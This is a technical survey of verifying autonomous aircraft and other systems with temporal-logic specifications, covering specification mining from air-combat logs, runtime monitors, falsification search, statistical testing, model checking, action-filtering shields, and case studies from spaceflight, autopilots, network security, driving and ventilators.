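Three of the six clauses fail, so a monitor using this formula would report that the mission failed its losses objective even though it lost no aircraft.

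None of the twelve scripts describes a mission like this. The only scripted abort is variant F, where the aircraft turn back after losing more than half of the escorts. In the training data, when losses were low, the strikers had usually also reached the target and dropped their bombs, so the miner treated these events as part of the requirement. Shah and colleagues say that the weapon-release and enemy-loss clauses are not needed for the objective, and that the miner included them because those events often occurred when the objective was met. If the commander had seen and accepted a few safe returns, the data would have contained strong evidence against all three false clauses.

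The error could do damage if engineers used the formula on an autonomous aircraft. A log checker would penalise an aircraft for obeying a recall order. Shah and colleagues also mention learned specifications as a possible reward signal for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to maximise reward. An agent trained on this formula would earn no reward for retreating safely. It would have to continue to the target to satisfy a rule that was meant to limit losses.

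Craven and colleagues point out that a reader can see the unnecessary requirements and delete them. This is an advantage over a neural network, whose errors are much harder to find. For the losses formula, however, the deletion is easy only because the right answer was already known. The reader would delete five of the six clauses and be left with the objective the commander had originally stated.

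For air superiority, the reader has no written definition to compare the formula with. An expert might reasonably keep the clause about 75% enemy losses, delete it, or change the number, and the 24 missions would provide little evidence for any of these choices. Neither publication reports scores for formulas that an expert had edited. Scoring edited formulas would be closer to how people would use the method, with the miner generating candidate clauses and a commander deciding which ones express the requirement.

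### Later work on air-combat data

No later study in the open literature appears to have mined temporal-logic formulas from air-combat logs. The closest work, *Learning Temporal Logic Properties* (2022), reports formulas learned from 10,000 flight traces of an unmanned aircraft that was not in combat, with no failed examples. One of them, found in 36 seconds, is **F** *x*₃ → **G** *x*₃, where *x*₃ means that the aircraft is gliding. It means that the aircraft either glides throughout a trace or never glides. This work used more than 400 times as many logs as the air-combat study, but nobody had judged whether the aircraft should fly that way.

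Most research on air combat has used other methods. *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* (2026) uses three rules to recognise an attacking manoeuvre, one of which is that the distance between the two aircraft is shrinking. The researchers derived these rules by hand from pilots' close-combat doctrine. Their program calculates the share of time steps in which each rule holds and passes the results to a decision tree. This method tolerates brief exceptions, whereas a single exception violates an "always" clause.

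*Fighter Jet Navigation and Combat using Deep Reinforcement Learning with Explainable AI* (2025) studies a learned fighter agent, which is closer to the systems that would need checking. The paper explains the agent's choices by comparing the reward for each chosen action with the reward for each alternative, averaged over 1,000 simulated episodes. For example, shooting earned more than the alternatives in situations where the agent chose it. The comparison can't show whether the reward itself matches what a commander wants.

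*SAT-RTS* (2026) does extract tactics from sequences of actions, but in a real-time strategy game. The program finds recurring patterns in the opening moves of successful solutions, and the researchers identify by hand the tactics behind them, such as concentrating all fire on one enemy unit. These patterns, too, may include habits that did not contribute to the success.

Logs of engagements flown by people would help, because they contain human decisions and mistakes that the JSAF scripts could not produce. *Development of a Human Piloted Air Combat Engagement Database* (2020) describes a collection of such engagements, flown in simulated cockpits. A miner would also need a commander's verdict on each engagement. Secrecy would also make it hard for outsiders to check a specification mined from real combat missions. *PoKER* (2026), which presents a machine-learning model that estimates how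 likely an air-to-air missile is to destroy its target, notes that others cannot fully reproduce its results because the data are classified.

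## Checking an autonomous system once a formula is in hand

Once engineers have a formula, hand-written or mined, a program can check any log against it in a fraction of a second. But the decision to let an autonomous aircraft fly also concerns flights not yet recorded, so engineers also search simulations for violations, sample random runs, explore models exhaustively and block unwanted actions in flight. None of these checks tests the formula itself, so an error in it affects every result.

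### Monitoring with an automaton

A monitor usually runs as an automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states that reads the trace one step at a time. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, note that an equivalent automaton exists for every LTL formula. The toy mission's ordering clause, ¬*r* **U** *e*, needs three states:

| Current state | Next state if *e* is true | Next state if *e* is false and *r* is true | Next state if both are false |
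|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | Satisfied | Violated | Undecided |
| Satisfied | Satisfied | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

The monitor starts in "undecided". On Log A, both propositions are false at steps 0 and 1, so the monitor stays there. At step 2, half of the hostile aircraft are down, and the monitor moves permanently to "satisfied". On Log B, the striker releases its last weapon at step 2 while *e* is still false, so the monitor moves to "violated". If a log ends in "undecided", the clause is false under "until" and true under "weak until".

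The monitor stores only its current state, so each step takes the same small amount of work however long the flight lasts. The full objective, which also requires the striker to survive and hit the target, needs five states: one for a violation and four to track whether the hit and the ordering clause are settled. The number of states can grow exponentially with the length of the formula.

The same automaton can run during a flight, but the labelling function then has less information. After an exercise, the log contains every loss on both sides. In the air, the aircraft has only its own sensors and radio links, and its software may count a fighter as down when the fighter has only dropped off the radar. A live monitor also reports the violation in Log B only after the weapon has been released.

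For signal temporal logic, a monitor computes robustness, the margin by which a run satisfies or violates the formula. *RTAMT* (2025) presents a tool for this and uses it to compare simulated runs. In one example, the researchers varied the frequency and amplitude of an input to a control system, ran 16 simulations, and mapped the robustness of each. The map shows which inputs bring the system closest to a violation, but untested inputs between the 16 points could still cause one.

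### Searching simulations for a violation

Falsification replaces the fixed grid with a guided search. *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems* (2024) describes the usual loop. The program picks an input, runs the simulation, and computes the robustness of the result. If the value is negative, it has found a violation and stops. Otherwise it tries another input, continuing until it runs out of time or simulations.

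Suppose the striker must stay at least 10 km from the nearest hostile aircraft for 60 seconds, and the program can choose where a hostile fighter starts and when it turns. A random first choice leaves a margin of 4 km above that limit. Moving the fighter slightly reduces the margin to 2.5 km, so the program continues in that direction. If the margin falls below zero, the striker has violated the requirement, and engineers can replay that engagement. The program needs only the system's inputs and outputs, so it can test a neural network without analysing its weights.

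Because accurate simulators can be slow, *Optimizing Falsification for Learning-Based Control Systems* (2024) combines several simulators of different accuracy. It uses a statistical model to estimate the robustness of untried scenarios from earlier runs, then uses these estimates to choose the next scenario and the simulator to run it on.

A violation found in this way is real, at least in the simulator, but an unsuccessful search is only weak evidence that no violation exists. Koll and colleagues tested their robustness calculations on formulas chosen so that simulated annealing, a standard search method, would find a violation in 55% to 90% of attempts. Every formula had a violation, but a single search missed it 10% to 45% of the time. At a success rate of 55%, five independent searches would all fail only about 2% of the time. For a new system, however, the success rate is unknown and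 could be close to zero.

The search for a violation can fail because robustness often does not indicate which inputs to try next. *Exploring Behaviors of Hybrid Systems via the Voronoi Bias over Output Signals* (2024) gives examples in which a common optimiser almost always stopped immediately because all nearby inputs had the same robustness. It recommends also exploring the system's range of behaviour without regard to robustness. Engineers can also accidentally exclude the violation from the search. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) notes that engineers often simplify the search by allowing only inputs made of straight segments between fixed times. Similarly, a search that varies only one hostile fighter's route will never find a failure that requires two fighters.

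Mined LTL formulas are especially awkward to falsify because a true-or-false verdict gives no margin to reduce. For the toy ordering clause, an engineer could use the time between the losses and the last release as a margin. The engineer would similarly need to translate each proposition in a mined formula back into measurements.

If the formula contains a spurious clause, the search may return an acceptable flight that violates that clause. With the mined losses formula from the air-combat study, for example, the search could quickly find a recalled mission in which every aircraft lands safely. Engineers who trust the formula would then try to fix a system that had behaved well. If they show the flight to the commander first and he accepts it, they have the kind of evidence they can use to remove the clause.

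### What a series of clean runs proves

Random sampling can give an upper bound on how often violations occur. If a share *p* of all runs violates the formula, the probability of seeing no violation in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a violation rate of 1% and 300 runs, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The probability is even lower for higher violation rates, so 300 runs without a violation put the rate below about 1% with 95% confidence.

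| Independent runs without a violation | Upper limit on the violation rate, 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single violation in 300 runs raises the upper limit on the violation rate to about 1.6%. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) uses the two-sided version of this calculation, the Clopper-Pearson interval. It reports a 99% confidence interval of 0.9947 to 1 for the success rate of an agent that reached its goal in every simulation, which is the interval the formula gives for 1,000 runs.

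The limit applies only to that simulator, that formula, that version of the software, and the mix of scenarios the testers drew the runs from. If real opponents use a tactic missing from the mix, the limit does not cover it. If engineers change the software after a failure, they need a new series of runs.

Test runs can also easily fail to be independent. Running each of the twelve air-combat scripts 25 times would produce 300 logs, but if repeated runs of a script always gave the same verdict, there would be only twelve independent tests, and the limit would be 22% instead of 1%. Runs from a falsification search are not independent either, because the program chooses each one using the results of the previous one.

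### Model checking a pilot program

Model checking covers every behaviour of a model rather than a sample of them. The checker runs the agent's program in a controlled environment and tests the formula while the program runs. Wherever more than one thing can happen next, such as a sensor alert or no alert, the checker follows each branch. If it finds a violation, it prints the sequence of events that led to it. The number of branches can grow exponentially, which limits the size of program the checker can handle.

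The Rules of the Air project, which Sogokon and colleagues use as an example, is an early application to aircraft. Its researchers wrote all the formulas by hand. Webster, Fisher and colleagues, in *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, began with three rules:

- Turn right if another aircraft approaches head-on.
- Make all turns to the left near an aerodrome unless told otherwise.
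- Do not taxi without permission.

The researchers chose the first two partly because these can conflict. For a simple controller, the model checker SPIN took milliseconds per rule. They also checked a more sophisticated agent with 44 plans, whose program selects a plan using stored statements about its situation, which the researchers call beliefs. Checking this agent with a different checker took minutes to hours.

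The researchers also planted a mistake in the agent, which the checker found. They removed the priority of collision avoidance over navigation, so the agent would start turning right to avoid an aircraft, then turn left again to follow its route.

The researchers also had to change a formula after adding plans that take the other aircraft's intention into account. If an approaching aircraft drops its left wing, it is probably about to turn left, and a right turn by the agent would increase the risk of collision. With the new plans, the agent sometimes turned left. The original formula would have counted this safer turn as a violation, so they replaced it with separate formulas for each intention.

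### Twenty-three properties and a fuel error

Webster, Cameron and colleagues extended the work to 23 properties in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, drawing some from the Rules of the Air and others from interviews with experts about what a competent pilot does. They translated three collision-avoidance rules, including the duty to take "all possible measures", into the same formula: if the agent's data contain an intruder on a collision course, the agent eventually enters its emergency-avoidance phase. They justified this by assuming that the sensors, route planner and flight controls work correctly. The formula has no deadline, so an agent that reacted a minute late would still satisfy it.

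The checker also found an error that simulated flights had missed. One property required the agent to delete every fuel reading eventually, so that it would never plan with an old one. The checker reported a violation after 5 minutes and 41 seconds. The agent received fuel readings at three points in a mission but deleted them at only two, so it could have held two different readings and approved a route that the aircraft lacked the fuel to fly. The simulated flights had not revealed this because the aircraft always had plenty of fuel. The researchers fixed the mistake by adding one instruction, and a full check, which took almost two hours, then found no violation.

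Another rule required a separation of at least 500 feet, so the model needed actual positions and speeds. The researchers checked a head-on encounter for sensor ranges from about 16,700 to 20,000 feet, in steps of one metre, and the rule held each time. With a sensor range of 20,000 feet, however, their model gave a minimum separation of 1,129 feet, while a detailed flight simulator gave 820, partly because the model let the aircraft change heading instantly. With a realistic turn rate of 0.83 degrees per second, the rule still held, and the model's minimum separation fell to 929 feet, still 109 feet above the simulator's figure.

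More physical detail can also reduce coverage. If the model has only a sensor that reports "intruder" or "no intruder", the checker can try both values at every point. In a model with realistic flight paths, an intruder may never approach head-on, so the checker would never test the agent's response to that approach. Webster and colleagues recommend several models with different levels of detail.

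### Learned policies

The pilot agent consisted of readable plans written by people. Modern agents often contain neural networks, which have too many possible inputs to check one by one. Peper and colleagues address this for systems that use a network to estimate their position or target from sensor data. They divide the space into tiles, measure the network's errors in each tile, and use these measurements to calculate a range for the probability of each error. A probabilistic model checker then uses the worst values within these ranges to compute the lowest probability that the system satisfies a temporal-logic formula.

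In one test, a simulated agent had to reach a waypoint within 100 steps without hitting a barrier. The researchers collected 200 estimates in each of 576 tiles. From the farthest starting point, the guaranteed probability of success was 0.69, with 95% confidence in the model. This figure is cautious, since the agent succeeded every time in separate simulations under normal conditions.

The guarantee also depends strongly on tile size. In a small comparison, it was 0.036 with 1.0-unit tiles and 0.9998 with 0.5-unit tiles, so a low value may come from the coarseness of the model rather than from a dangerous agent. The main test also used 0.5-unit tiles but gave much lower guarantees, and the paper does not explain the difference.

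A change in the environment can make the guarantee wrong. For a model with a guarantee of 0.58, Peper and colleagues added a constant error to the estimates. The agent succeeded in 50.5% of runs with an error of 2.45 units, but in only 2.5% with an error of 3.00 units. They propose a second check that compares the model with data from the new environment. Its score was between 0.65 and 0.78 in four normal environments and zero in ten altered ones. This separates the two groups perfectly, but Peper and colleagues excluded smaller errors, which would have been the hardest cases, because they could not be certain whether those environments still fitted the model.

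They also tested a small car that has to climb a hill, using a network that estimates its position from images. The model checker guaranteed a 99.9% chance of success from two starting points. Both are close to the goal, and the car starts near its top speed, so it needs only a few time steps to get there. The researchers name scalability as the main limitation. An air battle has far more variables than the two in each of these tests.

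### Filtering an agent's actions in flight

A filter, often called a shield, uses the formula to change the agent's actions. Beirami and Islam (2026), in *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control*, tested one on a simulated F-16. They used reinforcement learning to train an agent to hold a target airspeed by controlling the throttle. In normal conditions, the airspeed had to stay within 5% of the target during the last 10 seconds of a 60-second run.

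The filter relies on conformal prediction, a method that uses past errors to put a band around new predictions. It works as follows:

1. The researchers record runs in normal conditions and fit a simple equation that predicts the next airspeed from the current airspeed, engine power and throttle.
2. On separate data, they find the error that 70% of the predictions stay within. This becomes the width of the band on each side of a prediction.
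3. During a run, the agent proposes a throttle setting every 0.1 seconds. The filter considers the settings that the throttle can reach in that time, predicts a band of airspeeds up to six steps ahead for each, and computes the lowest robustness in the band.
4. If any setting keeps the lowest robustness positive, the filter applies the "most permissive" one, presumably the one closest to the agent's proposal. Otherwise it applies the setting with the largest margin.

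Beirami and Islam compared this filter with the agent alone and with a simpler filter in four scenarios. The disturbances grew from one scenario to the next, and the requirement became stricter. The table gives the number of runs, out of 20, that satisfied the formula.

| Scenario | Allowed deviation and period | Agent alone | Simpler filter | Conformal filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 5%, last 10 s | 20 | 20 | 20 |
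| Mild | 4%, last 8 s | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Moderate | 3%, last 6 s | 18 | 19 | 20 |
| Strong | 2%, last 5 s | 12 | 15 | 19 |

In the strong scenario, the conformal filter did better than the agent alone by 19 to 12, a difference that would be unusual by chance (*p* ≈ 0.02 in Fisher's exact test). Its lead over the simpler filter, 19 to 15, could well be chance (*p* ≈ 0.18). Beirami and Islam call the simpler filter a rule-based STL shield, but as they describe it, it only limits how quickly the throttle can change. Temporal logic therefore did not contribute to the improvement from 12 to 15.

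They also conclude that the conformal filter provides a strong probabilistic guarantee, but their settings do not support this. The band covers 70% of single-step predictions, and the filter uses predictions up to six steps ahead. If the errors were independent, all six predictions would stay within the band only about 12% of the time. They also measured the errors in normal conditions, while the strong scenario has a different aerodynamic model, sensor noise and delays. The 95% success rate comes from 20 experimental runs, with a confidence interval of about 75% to 99.9%.

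The experiment was also much simpler than flying an F-16, because the simulation calculated only airspeed and engine power and kept everything else fixed in straight, level flight. The conformal filter slowed the agent, which took 6.3 seconds to settle after a change of target speed in normal conditions, compared with 2.3 seconds without the filter.

For the toy ordering clause, a filter could use the automaton directly and block the last release whenever it would lead to "violated". This prevents the wrong order but can't cause the hostile losses that the clause requires. If those losses never reach half of the hostile aircraft, the striker keeps its last weapon and the log ends in "undecided", so the filter can enforce only weak until. No filter that only blocks actions can enforce **F** *h*, the requirement to hit the target.

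Errors in the formula are more dangerous in a filter than in a monitor. A spurious clause causes a false alarm in a monitor, which somebody can overrule after the flight, but in a filter it blocks a correct action when the aircraft needs it.

### Checking a command before the mission

Sometimes the formula comes from a spoken or written order. *Reachability-based Temporal Logic Verification for Reliable LLM-guided Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Choi, Pant and colleagues, 2026) uses a large language model to translate an operator's command into signal temporal logic. A second program then checks whether the vehicle can carry out the command. It splits the formula into clauses and calculates, for each one, the set of starting points from which the vehicle can satisfy it. If the vehicle's starting point is outside one of these sets, the system rejects the mission and tells the operator which clause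 is impossible.

In one scenario, a simulated school bus had to reach three stops within 30 minutes, but a closed road made one of them unreachable. ChatGPT-4o judged the mission feasible, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 judged it possibly feasible. The reachability check correctly rejected all three models' formulas. A single mission with models from 2024 and 2025 is weak evidence about current models, but it shows that an independent calculation can catch an error in a language model's reasoning.

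Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the check can miss conflicts between clauses. For example, if a drone can reach either of two places in time but not both, the clause for each place would still pass separately. The check can also be too strict, because splitting an "until" clause replaces "stay out of the area until you reach the goal" with "stay out of the area for the whole mission".

The check also cannot show whether the formula matches the command. In a second scenario, the operator told a small drone not to enter area *t*₁ before reaching goal *g*₁, written ¬*t*₁ **U** *g*₁. ChatGPT-4o added an "always" in front. The clause must then hold at every moment, so the drone may not enter *t*₁ even after reaching the goal, except where the two areas overlap. The system accepted this formula, and the drone flew the mission successfully. The mistake had no visible effect because the drone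 did not need to enter *t*₁.

### How errors in the formula change the result

A mined formula will usually misclassify some missions, and the share of its alarms that are false depends on how common unacceptable missions are. Suppose that 2% of missions are unacceptable, and that the formula correctly classifies 90% of acceptable missions and 90% of unacceptable ones. Out of 1,000 missions, it flags 18 of the 20 unacceptable ones and 98 of the 980 acceptable ones, so only 18 of the 116 alarms, about 16%, are correct.

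The same calculation is possible with the error rates of the air-combat miner, again assuming that 2% of missions are bad:

| Source of the error rates | Bad missions flagged | Good missions flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 90% | 10% | 16% |
| Losses | 9 of 9 | 3 of 15 | 9% |
| Target | 5 of 8 | 4 of 16 | 5% |
| Air superiority | 5 of 8 | 5 of 16 | 4% |

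These error rates are rough because they come from very few missions, but even for the miner's best objective, a commander would review about ten alarms for each real problem. This may be acceptable in a debrief, where reviewing an alarm takes a few minutes, but it would be a serious problem in a live monitor that calls off attacks. Crews who see mostly false alarms may also start to ignore them.

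In the illustration, only two of the 884 missions that pass without an alarm are bad. This low rate is mostly due to the assumption that 98% of missions are good to begin with.

Errors in the formula also change what a clean test series means. If the formula had an independent 10% chance of rejecting each good flight, a perfect system would complete 300 runs without an alarm only about once in 50 trillion attempts. In practice, a formula's errors tend to recur on the same kind of flight. A system can therefore pass all 300 runs if the scenarios never include that kind of flight, or if engineers have adjusted the system until it also satisfies the formula's spurious clauses.

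Missed failures can be just as systematic. An autopilot that holds back only its last weapon and fires the others early could satisfy the toy ordering clause in every run. After 300 such runs, testers could correctly report that the clause's violation rate is below 1%, even though the commander would reject every flight.

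## Case reports from spaceflight, flight control, driving and medicine

Outside air combat, engineers have applied log checking and learning to spacecraft, autopilots, network equipment, cars and ventilators. In most of these cases, people wrote the formulas, and anything they learned from the logs was usually a model of the system to check the formulas against. Of the studies described below, only one on driving and one in medicine mined the formulas.

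### Command logs from a Mars mission

The Mars Science Laboratory, which landed the Curiosity rover in 2012, is an early case of formal log checking on real flight software. Barringer, Groce, Havelund and Smith describe it in *An Entry Point for Formal Methods* (2010), written while NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory was still testing the software. Their tool, LogScope, reads the logs the software already produces for communicating with the spacecraft, so the testers did not have to add recording code.

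After every command, a typical rule requires the log to show that the software dispatched the command and then completed it successfully. This is the delayed-reaction pattern, except that the later events must also carry the name and number of the same command. Without that link, a success report for command 17 would also count for command 18. Simple propositions like those of the toy mission cannot express the link unless the engineer defines a separate set of them for every command.

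People wrote these rules by hand. Barringer and colleagues describe the project as work in progress and treat learning the rules from logs as an open research problem. The case therefore supports monitoring with hand-written formulas but provides no evidence for specification mining.

### Learning a state machine from an autopilot

Two studies from the University of Ottawa, both from 2026, use logs in a different way. They learn a state machine that imitates an autopilot, then check the machine against formulas that the researchers wrote. Both use a method called MELA, and both work with autopilot models in Simulink, a program for building and simulating control systems as block diagrams. The method has five main steps:

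1. A program runs the simulated system with varied inputs and samples the results at fixed intervals.
2. It selects the inputs that best predict the system's state and divides their ranges into intervals such as "low", "medium" and "high". A decision tree chooses the boundaries where the state tends to change.
3. It arranges the resulting traces in a tree, in which traces that begin the same way share a branch.
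4. It merges points in the tree that have the same output, as long as the merged machine still agrees with every trace.
5. A model checker tests the formulas on the merged machine.

Merging lets the machine describe behaviour that nobody recorded. Suppose the logs contain a single low input, after which the system stays in "safe". If the program merges the two "safe" points, the machine predicts that the system would stay safe after any number of low inputs. This may be right, but the logs contain no evidence for it.

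The boundaries in step 2 matter for the same reason as the choice of propositions in specification mining. If an input of 47 leads to one state and an input of 52 to another, but both count as "medium", two traces with identical inputs have different results, and no deterministic machine can reproduce both. The later study splits the interval when this happens, and removes traces only if splitting doesn't help.

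### Twenty-five-second flights

In *Statistical Machine Learning for Automata-Based Modelling of Simulink Autopilot System*, Faghihi (2026) simulated 2,000 flights for each of four commanded altitudes (7,100, 7,180, 7,260 and 7,300 feet), all starting at 7,220 feet. A program, not an expert, assigned every moment of a flight to one of four states, from "certain fail" to "certain pass", using a score relative to the commanded altitude.

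The thesis compares MELA with a manual baseline that divides each input into three equal intervals. MELA's machines had 11.6% fewer states and transitions on average, and their accuracy on unseen flights averaged 18.5 percentage points higher (about 93.7% against 75.2%). The thesis also states that all 24 MELA machines were smaller than their counterparts, but its table shows that 21 had fewer states, two had the same number, and one had more (29 against 27).

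One of the method's safeguards had no effect. The program is supposed to discard any interval whose purity, a measure of how far its data belong to a single state, is below 0.10, but with four states purity cannot fall below 0.25. In the thesis's example, the six leaves of the decision tree have purities between 0.26 and 0.54, so the intervals separate the states only weakly.

Faghihi restated an altitude-tracking requirement from a published autopilot benchmark as two rules to check. The aircraft should move through the four states one at a time, towards "certain pass" during a climb and towards "certain fail" during a descent. Each rule has a lenient version, in which the aircraft may also stay in its current state, and a strict version, in which it must reach the next state at the next recorded step.

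Each version gives 144 checks, covering six transitions, six combinations of pitch and throttle, and four data sets. The lenient version passed every check, but the strict version failed 31. Faghihi does not consider these failures defects. At the stated sampling rate, the next step is only a fortieth of a second later, and an aircraft that has just begun a long climb needs longer than that. This explanation fits the data sets with a target of 7,300 feet, but seven of the 21 violations during climbs come from data sets with the nearer target of 7,260 feet.

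The rules themselves have a more serious problem. In the thesis's worked example, "boundary fail" means slightly below the commanded altitude, and "certain pass" means a stable margin above it. Read literally, the descent rule requires the aircraft to descend through its commanded altitude and stay below it, so an aircraft that levelled off at the right height would violate the strict version. The benchmark requirement is to track an altitude, so the translation seems to have changed its meaning, and no result from the model checker could have revealed this.

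### Reaching an altitude within 500 seconds

The later study, *Synthesizing Behavioural Models of Cyber-Physical Systems Using Automata Learning* (Ayoughi, Jodat and colleagues, 2026), uses a requirement closer to what a pilot would want. When the autopilot is engaged, the aircraft should reach a specified altitude within 500 seconds. The autopilot model is for a De Havilland Beaver, a small propeller aircraft, and comes from a public benchmark by Lockheed Martin. A flight can miss the requirement, meet it with small oscillations around the target, or meet it robustly.

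The logs cover 125 minutes each of climbs and descents, equivalent to fifteen 500-second flights of each kind. The team gave the learning program only recorded behaviour and no examples of forbidden behaviour, because the documentation does not define precisely what is invalid. The logs did include flights that missed their altitude, since the inputs varied at random.

The climb results depend mainly on the pitch wheel, which controls whether the nose points up or down. The aircraft reached its target altitude when the wheel stayed at medium or high, but not when it stayed low. Ayoughi and colleagues found these results consistent with publications by the US Federal Aviation Administration. They then proposed a refined requirement, in which the aircraft has to reach the altitude only if its nose points the right way and, for a climb, the throttle is "sufficient".

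That refinement makes the requirement easier to meet. It may be reasonable if a pilot who holds the nose down is overriding the autopilot, but an engineer could also argue that an engaged autopilot should correct the nose position itself. The logs can't show which view is right, because they record only what the autopilot did. "Sufficient" throttle also has no numerical threshold, so any failed climb could be classed as having too little throttle.

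Two of the learned machines contradict each other. In the machine that contains only the pitch wheel, constant high pitch always leads from "met" to "robustly met", but in the one that also contains the throttle, high pitch with low throttle does not. Both machines come from the same flights, so they cannot both be right unless "high" means different pitch values in each.

The comparison with a manual baseline looks much better than in the thesis. Across the autopilot and a network intrusion detector, the learned machines had 49.2% fewer states and transitions than the manual baseline and were 41.7% more accurate. Most of the reduction comes from the intrusion detector. For the autopilot alone, the published counts give about 30% fewer states and 13% fewer transitions. The baseline was also very weak in places. Its throttle machines had only one input symbol, and a deterministic machine with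 one symbol always produces the same sequence of states, so they could not represent any effect of the throttle.

Ayoughi and colleagues tested the autopilot machines on six unseen climbs and six unseen descents. They define accuracy as the share of test traces that a machine accepts, and report 100% for the climbs and 86.96% for the descents. Six traces cannot give 86.96%, since the nearest possible values are 83.3% and 100%, so that figure must measure something else, perhaps the share of correctly predicted steps. At 95% confidence, a perfect result on six flights is still compatible with a machine that gets up to 39% of flights wrong.

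### What the learned model adds to the logs

Merging can create behaviour that never occurred, so when the merged machine violates a formula, Ayoughi and colleagues also check the tree of recorded traces. They report a violation only if the tree contains it too, which removes false alarms caused by merging.

It also means that the learned machine adds little to the verdict. Every recorded trace is a path through the merged machine, so any violation in the logs also appears in the machine, and a violation that appears only in the machine doesn't count. For the kind of formula used in the study, a monitor running over the logs would therefore give nearly the same answer. Ayoughi and colleagues guarantee their verdicts only for the recorded behaviour. The machine does provide a compact description that an engineer can read and question.

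### A network intrusion detector

The second system in the article is a commercial product by RabbitRun Technologies, which also supplied a co-author. It runs on a router and watches for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic. It reports one of five states: safe, warning, tending warning, tending alert or alert. Three laptops generated normal traffic and attacks for the test. The two written requirements were that the detector should move in stages from safe to warning to alert during an attack, and that it should move back in stages when the attack stops.

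The decision tree split the number of traffic flows at 454 and 3,500. Attacks in the lowest range left the detector in "safe", which violates the first requirement as written. The team's domain expert did not consider this a fault, because such small attacks do not degrade the service. The check was useful because it exposed a condition missing from the requirement. Without the expert, an engineer might have tried to repair a detector that worked as intended.

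The requirements do not cover the two "tending" states, so Ayoughi and colleagues used the learned machines to find out how the detector behaves in them. They then suggested adding the results to the requirement, for example that an attack of medium size "shall not" move the detector from a tending state to alert. The expert agreed with the observed behaviour and found the systematic evidence useful. Because the new rule came from observing this detector, the same detector will pass it. The rule could reveal a change in a later version, but if the present version reacts too slowly to medium attacks, the rule would make that fault a requirement.

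Ayoughi and colleagues learned three machines for one type of attack, each with different inputs, and the machines disagreed on two of the checks. In both, two machines satisfied the formula and one violated it. The team notes that the majority supports the formula, but voting is a poor way to decide here because, by their own procedure, the violation must also appear in the recorded traces. The intervals may not mean the same thing in all three machines, which would explain the disagreement, but confirming this would require examining the trace containing the violation.

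### Rules from traffic

Driving already has detailed written rules, and researchers have expressed some of them in temporal logic. Mining logs could still help with what the rules leave vague, such as how large a gap is safe. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) cites one attempt, *Mining road traffic rules with signal temporal logic and grammar-based genetic programming*. Genetic programming starts with many candidate formulas, keeps those that fit the data best, and combines and alters them to produce new ones. A grammar ensures that every candidate is well-formed.

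Rules are hard to learn from logs of ordinary traffic. A mining algorithm can turn a common habit, such as mild speeding, into a requirement. The logs also contain few examples of how good drivers respond to dangerous encounters, such as a car cutting in close ahead.

In *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) address this shortage by creating such encounters. A large language model drafts a formula from a description of the danger. Each clause names the vehicle it may move and the vehicles it may take into account, and a type checker rejects drafts that break these rules. Another program then changes existing traffic scenes as little as possible until they satisfy the formula, and a monitor accepts or rejects the result.

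The restrictions on each clause prevent a specific error. In one example without the right order of steps, the attacking car kept adjusting to the other car's evasive response. It cut in and braked to a stop, which would have caused a crash with a car that had not yet reacted. The monitor rejected this scene because the formula required an unsafe gap without a collision.

Zeng and colleagues judged their scenarios with a separate validity test as well as the formula. By that test, their method produced valid scenarios at a rate 14 percentage points higher than a method with hand-tuned weights. It produced at least one valid scenario for 11 of the 16 pre-crash situations that the public data could express. This is better than checking a generator only against its own formula, because if the formula is wrong, scenarios generated from it can pass the check and still be invalid.

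Zeng and colleagues used the new scenarios to train a driving program, which then failed less often in critical situations. The size of the improvement depended on the time gap that one clause required the car to keep, not on the method that generated the scenarios. A set of accepted and rejected logs often doesn't determine constants like this one.

### Breaths that a ventilator misses

Ventilators that assist breathing in intensive care are supposed to respond when a patient tries to inhale, but sometimes they do not. Bufo, Bartocci and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Logic Based Monitoring of Assisted Ventilation in Intensive Care Patients*, mined STL formulas to detect these ineffective efforts to inhale.

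They first built statistical models of normal and ineffective breaths from patient data. They then used an evolutionary algorithm to search for the structure of a formula that separates the two, and a second method to tune the formula's constants. The data included examples of both kinds. Because breaths are short, one patient can supply thousands of them, while an air force would need years to collect as many missions.

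The mined formula detects a known kind of event, so clinicians can compare each alarm with their own reading of the same breath. Its purpose is more modest than that of a mission specification, because it doesn't define how a ventilator should behave or what the patient needs. Bufo and colleagues describe their results as preliminary.

### Requirements, failures and faults

The Ottawa studies include enough detail for readers to count the outcomes of their checks. A formula of the form "whenever *p*, then *q*" is vacuously satisfied if *p* never happens, so such a result is not evidence of how the system responds to *p*.

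| Check | Satisfied | Vacuous | Violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faghihi, lenient rules | 81 | 63 | 0 |
| Faghihi, strict rules | 49 | 64 | 31 |
| Ayoughi and colleagues, autopilot climbs | 12 | 4 | 6 |
| Ayoughi and colleagues, intrusion detector (flow-count machines) | 10 | 18 | 8 |

Half of the checks on the intrusion detector were vacuous, including every check of its recovery from "alert" after an attack stops. The tests therefore never exercised that part of the second requirement. Ayoughi and colleagues explain that a vacuous result can mean either that the test data has a gap or that the system never allows the situation. An engineer has to find out which, for instance by trying to force the situation in a new test.

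Specification mining has the same problem. A log with no missile warnings satisfies both "after every warning, the aircraft turns away" and "after every warning, the aircraft flies straight on". A template miner such as Texada could return both. Separating vacuous results like these from real ones, as the Ottawa team does, would be a simple way to improve any list of mined clauses.

Violations were much easier to interpret when there was an independent written requirement. For small attacks on the network, the expert could compare the requirement with the behaviour and decide that the requirement was incomplete. The tending states had no such requirement, so the learned rule could only describe what the detector did. The air-combat miner had a similar problem with air superiority, for which the commander had an objective but no precise definition.

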